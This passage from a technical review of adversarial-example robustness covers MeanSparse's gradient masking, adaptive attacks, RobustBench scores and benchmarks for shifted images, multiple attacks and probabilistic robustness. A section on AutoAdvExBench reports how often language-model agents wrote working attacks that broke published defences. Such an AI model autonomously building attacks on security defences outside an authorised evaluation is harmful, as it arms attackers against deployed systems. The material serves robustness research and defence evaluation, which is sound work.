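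MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. It also raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points on ImageNet.

However, the operation also hides gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, a feature value of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero. If the attacker pushes the value past 0.45, the output jumps from 0.20 to more than 0.45, but the attacker cannot tell this from the gradient at 0.40. If the values in a channel follow a normal distribution and α = 0.25, the attack loses about 20% of its gradient information at each such operation, because that share of the values falls within the band.

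Amini and colleagues gave two reasons to think that the gain is real. The first is that a ResNet-18's accuracy also rose under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, from 57.4% to 60.3% with α = 0.20. This is some evidence for the gain, but Square is a weak attack on this network. Ordinary gradient attacks lowered the accuracy of the same two versions to about 49% and 50%, so many of the images classified correctly under Square have adversarial examples that it missed.

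The other reason is an adaptive attack, which they ran on the same ResNet-18. It uses 50 steps of PGD with the objective

CE(f(x + δ), y) − λ · Σ ‖ m ⊙ (z − z′) ‖

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and z and z′ are the features of the clean and attacked images just before each MeanSparse operation. The mask m is 1 where the clean feature lies inside the band and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The second term discourages changes to features that MeanSparse would erase, so the attack concentrates on the others.

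The table compares this adaptive attack with plain PGD and with APGD, which Amini and colleagues ran with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses. They tried two versions of the adaptive attack, and the table gives the lower result.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Adaptive attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% | 49.12% |
| α = 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% | 50.37% |
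| α = 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% | 51.36% |

The adaptive attack was slightly stronger than plain PGD, and most of the gain from MeanSparse remained. But it was three to four points weaker than APGD, which is not adapted to MeanSparse. It also steers the search away from the blocked features without restoring their gradients, so it cannot account for what happens when a feature leaves the band. Amini and colleagues describe the attack only for the small ResNet-18, not for the networks that set the records.

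The ImageNet results for MeanSparse are another warning sign. AutoAttack is normally stronger than 50-step PGD, and the original Swin-L had a robust accuracy of 59.56% under AutoAttack and 61.42% under PGD. With MeanSparse, the order is reversed, at 62.12% under AutoAttack and 61.78% under PGD. The clean accuracies reported with the two tests also differ slightly, so the network settings may not have been identical. If the settings were identical, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that a much simpler attack found.

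The choice of α matters less. Amini and colleagues tried several values and looked for the highest robust accuracy that left clean accuracy almost unchanged. For the redesigned WRN-70-16, they seem to have chosen α = 0.25 using the test images. That value gave the highest robust accuracy on the test set, 74.74% under APGD with cross-entropy. The best value on the training set, 0.20, would have given 74.52% on the test set, about 0.2 points lower.

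The attacks with BPDA recorded on RobustBench are better evidence, because they replace the missing gradients. With MeanSparse, the best known accuracy is lower than the original network's by 0.6 points for the WRN-94-16, 2.1 points for the redesigned WRN-70-16, and 0.4 points for the CIFAR-100 WRN-70-16, so the reported gain disappears in all three cases. The 75.28% is therefore no longer good evidence of an improvement. These results don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, though, because the originals may have faced only AutoAttack, and an equally thorough attack might lower their scores too.

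A simple further test would be to attack the original network and try the resulting images on the MeanSparse version, as the researchers did with the front end in *A Curious Case*. The two versions share all their weights, so many of the same images would probably fool both. Testing both networks on the combined set of attacked images would give a fairer comparison than the current scores.

### Letting language models test defences

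If every new defence needs its own attack, testing depends on a few experts. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language models can do this work without help. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on old software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

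An agent, which is a language model that can write and run code, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that stay within the budget. The agent succeeds if the altered images lower the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. It first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends FGSM to a repeated attack such as PGD.

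The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, tested Claude models up to 3.7 Sonnet. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents.

| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

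The difference between the columns shows how much code quality matters, because the course defences use the same ideas as published ones but have clean, simple code. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 correctly, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with the repeated attack. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version does not have.

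Masked gradients also stopped the agents. In some cases an agent obtained a gradient and followed it, but did not reach adversarial examples. It never found a way to correct this, a task that Tramèr and colleagues considered impossible to automate.

These success rates do not measure how many of the 51 defences are robust. An attack may fail because the agent is weak, and a successful attack may not show that the original defence is weak, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify the defence or use settings that were not ideal. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training. This probably helped little, since giving the model the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

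The results are also more than a year old. The project's public records, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the conference version only up to Opus 4. Between the two versions, the best research result rose from 21% with a single agent to 37% with a combination, so newer models may well do better. The March attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough to try them on every new defence before publication.

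### Why adversarial training lost only a few points

Adversarially trained networks have also lost accuracy under stronger attacks, but much less than most of these defences have. The table compares a weaker and a stronger test of the same networks on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Weaker test | Stronger test | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
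| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| TRADES with 500,000 extra photographs | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
| WRN-94-16 with 300 million synthetic images | 76.36% | 73.71% | 2.7 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 7.40% | 45.0 |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 90.8% | 18.2% | 72.6 |

The weaker test was 50-step PGD for the WRN-94-16, AutoAttack for the neural ODE and the random ensemble, and the evaluation in the original paper or an earlier attack for the rest. The losses are therefore not exactly comparable, but the choice of tests cannot explain the difference between a loss of about three points and one of 45 or more.

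One reason is that adversarial training changes a network's weights and adds nothing that an attacker has to work around. The gradients remain usable, so even an ordinary PGD attack gives a result fairly close to that of a much stronger attack. For this reason, Carlini, Rando and colleagues included only a few versions of adversarial training in their benchmark, since one can attack the dozens of published variants in almost the same way despite their different training methods.

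Training also pushes the network to resist real attacks, because at every step PGD searches for input changes that fool the current weights, and the update corrects the resulting mistakes. A network could in principle learn to obscure its gradients without becoming robust. Networks trained with single-step FGSM had failed against PGD, but it is much harder to defeat ten PGD steps from a random starting point this way.

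Defences based on adversarial training can be much less robust than reported. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of bilateral adversarial training to under 30%, far below the reported figure. The drops were small only for networks trained against a strong attack and tested without additional components.

Synthetic data does not weaken this protection, because it changes only the training images. The training attack, the network and its gradients stay the same, and the WRN-94-16 lost no more than the networks trained without synthetic images. If the gain from these images came from masking, stronger attacks should have removed more of it.

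The current scores may not be final. AutoAttack's most effective attacks closely resemble the PGD used in training, and a very different search method might find adversarial examples that both miss. But when Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues ran an extra attack on their own networks, it barely lowered the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, although it scales poorly to larger models and its protection does not carry over to other threat models.

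## Other perturbations, other images and other measures of robustness

A RobustBench score covers one kind of change, at one size, made to one set of test images. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images against l-infinity attacks, has 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 in l-infinity. Huang and colleagues also list its robust accuracy at 0.5 in l2, which is 69.78%. The same architecture trained against l2 attacks reaches 84.97% on that l2 test, which is about 15 points above the l-infinity network and the highest "best known" accuracy in RobustBench's l2 ranking.

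### Why one norm cannot stand in for another

Training under one budget leaves out many of the changes that the other allows, and the two budgets can require different classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier can use either one strong input with a value of 0.4 or 1,000 weak inputs with a value of 0.02 each. If it uses only the strong input, an l-infinity attacker can lower the score from 0.4 to 0.37, but an l2 attacker can lower it to −0.1 and flip the label. If it adds up the weak inputs instead, the score is 20. An l2 attacker can lower that score only to 4.2, but an l-infinity attacker can lower it to −11.4 and flip the label.

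A classifier that gives the strong input 40 times the weight of each weak one would resist both attackers, but resisting both isn't always possible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some simple kinds of data, more robustness to one type of change must mean less robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and noted that a defence against one type sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to others.

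### Shifted images and unseen attacks

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks on images and attacks that differ from those in training. For CIFAR-10, it used four other image sets: two of new photographs from Tiny Images, one of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and one of artistic renditions. It also applied 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. It attacked all these images at the usual budget.

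The second half of the benchmark keeps the original test images and changes the attack. It tests networks trained at 8/255 in l-infinity against six other attacks: l-infinity at 12/255, l2 at 0.5, small spatial warps (StAdv), colour changes (ReColor), PPGD and LPA. The last two limit the change by LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look.

Testing one network on all the shifted images requires 79 attacks, which would take too long with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues instead used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gave robust accuracies within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average.

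On CIFAR-10, networks trained for l-infinity robustness lost an average of 18 points on shifted images and 18 points under unseen attacks. Networks trained for l2 robustness lost 20 and 42 points. The 42-point loss is partly due to the choice of attacks, since the l2 networks faced l-infinity changes at 8/255, whose l2 norm can be over three times that of any change they had trained on.

The next table gives the average robust accuracy of four versions of the WRN-70-16 on each half of the benchmark, according to Li and colleagues.

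| Extra training images | Standard test | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | 29.4% |
| Real photographs from Tiny Images | 66.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 66.2% | 42.8% | 33.7% |
| 50 million from EDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |

Networks trained with synthetic images still beat those trained without extra data on shifted images and under unseen attacks, but by less than on the standard test. For a WRN-70-16 trained with EDM images, the lead was 13.5 points on the standard test, 8.5 on shifted images and 6.4 under unseen attacks. Replacing DDPM's images with EDM's added 4.5 points on the standard test but only 1.6 on shifted images. Using real photographs instead of DDPM's images gave no gain on shifted images and only 0.3 points under unseen attacks.

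### How well the standard score predicts the others

For most kinds of shifted image, a straight line predicts a network's robust accuracy from its standard score very well, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation between networks that the line accounts for.) The published figures for CIFAR-10 imply these two lines, where R is the standard score in per cent:

robust accuracy on shifted images ≈ 0.71 · R − 5.2

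robust accuracy under unseen attacks ≈ 0.47 · R + 4.8

Each point gained on the standard test comes with a gain of about 0.7 points on shifted images and half a point under unseen attacks. The EDM network falls below these two trend lines by 0.8 and 2.1 points, respectively.

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a perfect standard score and got 66% on shifted images and 52% under unseen attacks. They concluded that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under changed conditions. This is a long extrapolation, since the best network they tested had a standard score of 71%. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some attacked images no longer fit their label. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling of 90%, at which the line for shifted images gives only 59%.

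They also warn of diminishing returns, because more robust networks lose more points when conditions change. But the best and worst networks in their main table each kept about 57% of their starting score. On average over both halves of the benchmark, the best lost 30 points from 70.7%, and the worst lost 18 points from 43.3%.

The fitted lines are less reliable for choosing between leading networks. R² is lower for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast, and it falls further when the weaker networks are left out. The standard score predicts robustness at other budgets and norms fairly well, with an R² above 0.7, but it barely predicts robustness to LPA or StAdv.

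Some networks' rankings therefore change greatly. One trained with hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and weights to a fixed length, ranks 70th on the standard test but third over both halves of the benchmark. It scores 46.2% under unseen attacks, 16 points above the line. This may be real robustness, but Li and colleagues took the settings of the four attacks without a norm limit from earlier work and did not adapt them to each network. An attack tailored to this network might lower its score considerably.

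### Common corruptions

High accuracy on corrupted images does not imply robustness to attacks. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which then led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for common corruptions. Without an attack, its accuracy on their shifted images was 83.5%, compared with 64.6% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under the standard attack, CARD-Deck's accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 1.0%, while the ResNet-18's was 49.4%.

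Corruption can also weaken a defence. Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one WRN-28-10 trained on synthetic images. The synthetic images probably didn't cause this drop, because a ResNet-18 trained by the same method, also with synthetic images, did not have the problem. Noise did consistently cause large drops in networks trained with AutoAugment, the learned distortions that Carmon and colleagues had found unhelpful.

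### Many attacks at once

A real attacker can choose whichever method works best. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including spatial warps, colour changes and JPEG-style distortions, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across such different attacks, so Dai and colleagues divide each one by the accuracy of the best network for that attack, which they estimate by adversarial training against it. They call the result the competitiveness ratio:

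CR = 100 × (the network's accuracy under the attack) / (the best accuracy under that attack)

Suppose a network scores 60% on an attack where the specialist scores 75%, and 6% on another where the specialist scores 60%. The ratios of its scores to the specialist's are 80% and 10%, so its average is 45% and its worst case is 10%. A second measure, the stability constant, is how sharply accuracy changes when an attack becomes slightly stronger.

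Defences had improved average performance across attacks, but all 16 networks did worse than random guessing under their worst attack. The raw worst-case score depends heavily on which attacks are included, since a strong enough attack can defeat any network. The competitiveness ratio partly corrects for this, because a specialist will also do badly against a nearly unbeatable attack.

Training against a wider range of changes improves accuracy on unseen attacks but lowers it on the standard test. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 trained against changes limited by LPIPS. On the four unseen attacks without a norm limit, the ResNet-50 averaged 48.4% and the ResNet-18 averaged 19.1%. On the standard test, the ResNet-50 scored 28.6% and the ResNet-18 scored 49.4%. The comparison on unseen attacks favors the ResNet-50, because two of the four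 also use LPIPS and were not really new to it.

### How often random changes cause errors

All these tests search for the worst change an attacker can make. Probabilistic robustness is instead the probability that a network still classifies an image correctly after a random change within the budget. The two measures can give very different results, as the three-input classifier from the start shows. A budget of 8/255 is just enough for an attacker to flip its label, so the example counts as not robust. But only changes very close to the worst one flip the label. If each of the three inputs moves by a random amount within the budget, the label flips about once in 1,570 tries, so the probabilistic robustness is 99.94%.

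In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 networks and seven datasets. They tried 100 random changes on each test image that a network classified correctly. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in order of probabilistic robustness at 8/255. The other budget, 0.12, is nearly four times as large.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Probabilistic, 8/255 | Probabilistic, 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
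|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 99.56% | 93.93% | 22 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
| Clean logit pairing | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 94.54% | 36 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98% | 48.41% | 99.27% | 93.24% | 36 |
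| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |

The methods from PGD to adversarial logit pairing are forms of adversarial training. KL-PGD, for instance, attacks images the way TRADES does but trains on the attacked images the way PGD does. CVaR trains on the most damaging of 20 random changes to each image. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several PGD attacks and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples.

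The PRBench team also combined clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, the gap between training and test results, and training time into one score with equal weights. Adversarial training methods ranked highest. The team cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already improves it.

That suggestion is convincing for large random changes but not for small ones. The probabilistic figures exclude images that a network misclassifies before any noise is added. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under random noise. At 8/255, that share is 93.3% for the network trained on uniform noise, 92.6% for the ordinary one and 83.5% for the one trained with PGD. At 0.12, the PGD network leads with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% and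 44.6% for the other two. Someone who expects only slight noise and no attacker would do better without adversarial training.

A hundred tries per image are also too few to find rare errors. They would miss the three-input classifier's one-in-1,570 error about 94% of the time. None of the 13 methods uses synthetic images, so PRBench doesn't show how much those images improve probabilistic robustness.

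### The same 10,000 test images

Researchers have tested CIFAR-10 networks on the same 10,000 images for years. If they keep whatever scores best on those images, some of the improvement may be luck that would not carry over to new images.

Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally good networks and reports the one that scores best. If each pair disagrees on about 1,776 images (Rebuffi and colleagues' snapshots disagreed on at least that many), the reported score will be too high by roughly half a point on average, which is enough to reorder close entries. Amini and colleagues apparently used the test images to choose α for MeanSparse, and that choice added about 0.2 points. But selection on this scale cannot explain a rise in the record from 44% to over 73%.

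CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 offer a more direct check, each with 2,000 new test images from Tiny Images, the same source as CIFAR-10. If years of tuning had produced much of the progress, the networks with the highest standard scores should fall below the line on these sets. Li and colleagues do not list either set among the shifts where the standard score predicts poorly. They also found that how often two networks give the same answer on attacked CIFAR-10 images predicts how often they do so on attacked CIFAR-10.1 images, with an R² of 0.99.

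This supports the broad ranking, but the scores themselves could still be inflated. The correlation can be strong even if every network scores lower on the new photographs, and such a drop may only mean that those photographs are harder. With 2,000 images, a score near 70% has a standard error of one point, so half a point of inflation would be hard to detect. Networks trained on extra Tiny Images might also have seen some of the new test photographs, but this is not a problem for networks whose synthetic images came from generators trained only on CIFAR-10.

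### The case for a narrow benchmark

Croce and colleagues wanted a standard test that measures robustness as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. A narrow threat model makes this easier, because anyone can refute a claim of robustness with a list of altered images that stay within 8/255 and that the network gets wrong. RobustBench's scores for k-winners-take-all, the stable neural ODE and MeanSparse all fell because someone built a stronger attack for that threat model.

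Broad averages can hide such failures. In PRBench, the CVaR network kept 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a sign of gradient masking. Its probabilistic robustness was 98.67%, which does not reveal the problem. To check every defence as thoroughly, a benchmark with 180 attacks would need a tailored version of each attack, and few people would do that work.

Anyone choosing a network to use still needs the broader tests, because an attacker does not have to stay within the perturbation budget set by RobustBench. A narrow ranking can also steer researchers away from useful ideas. If the hypersphere network's results hold up against tailored attacks, it has one of the best defences against unseen changes, but its rank on the standard test gave researchers no reason to examine it.
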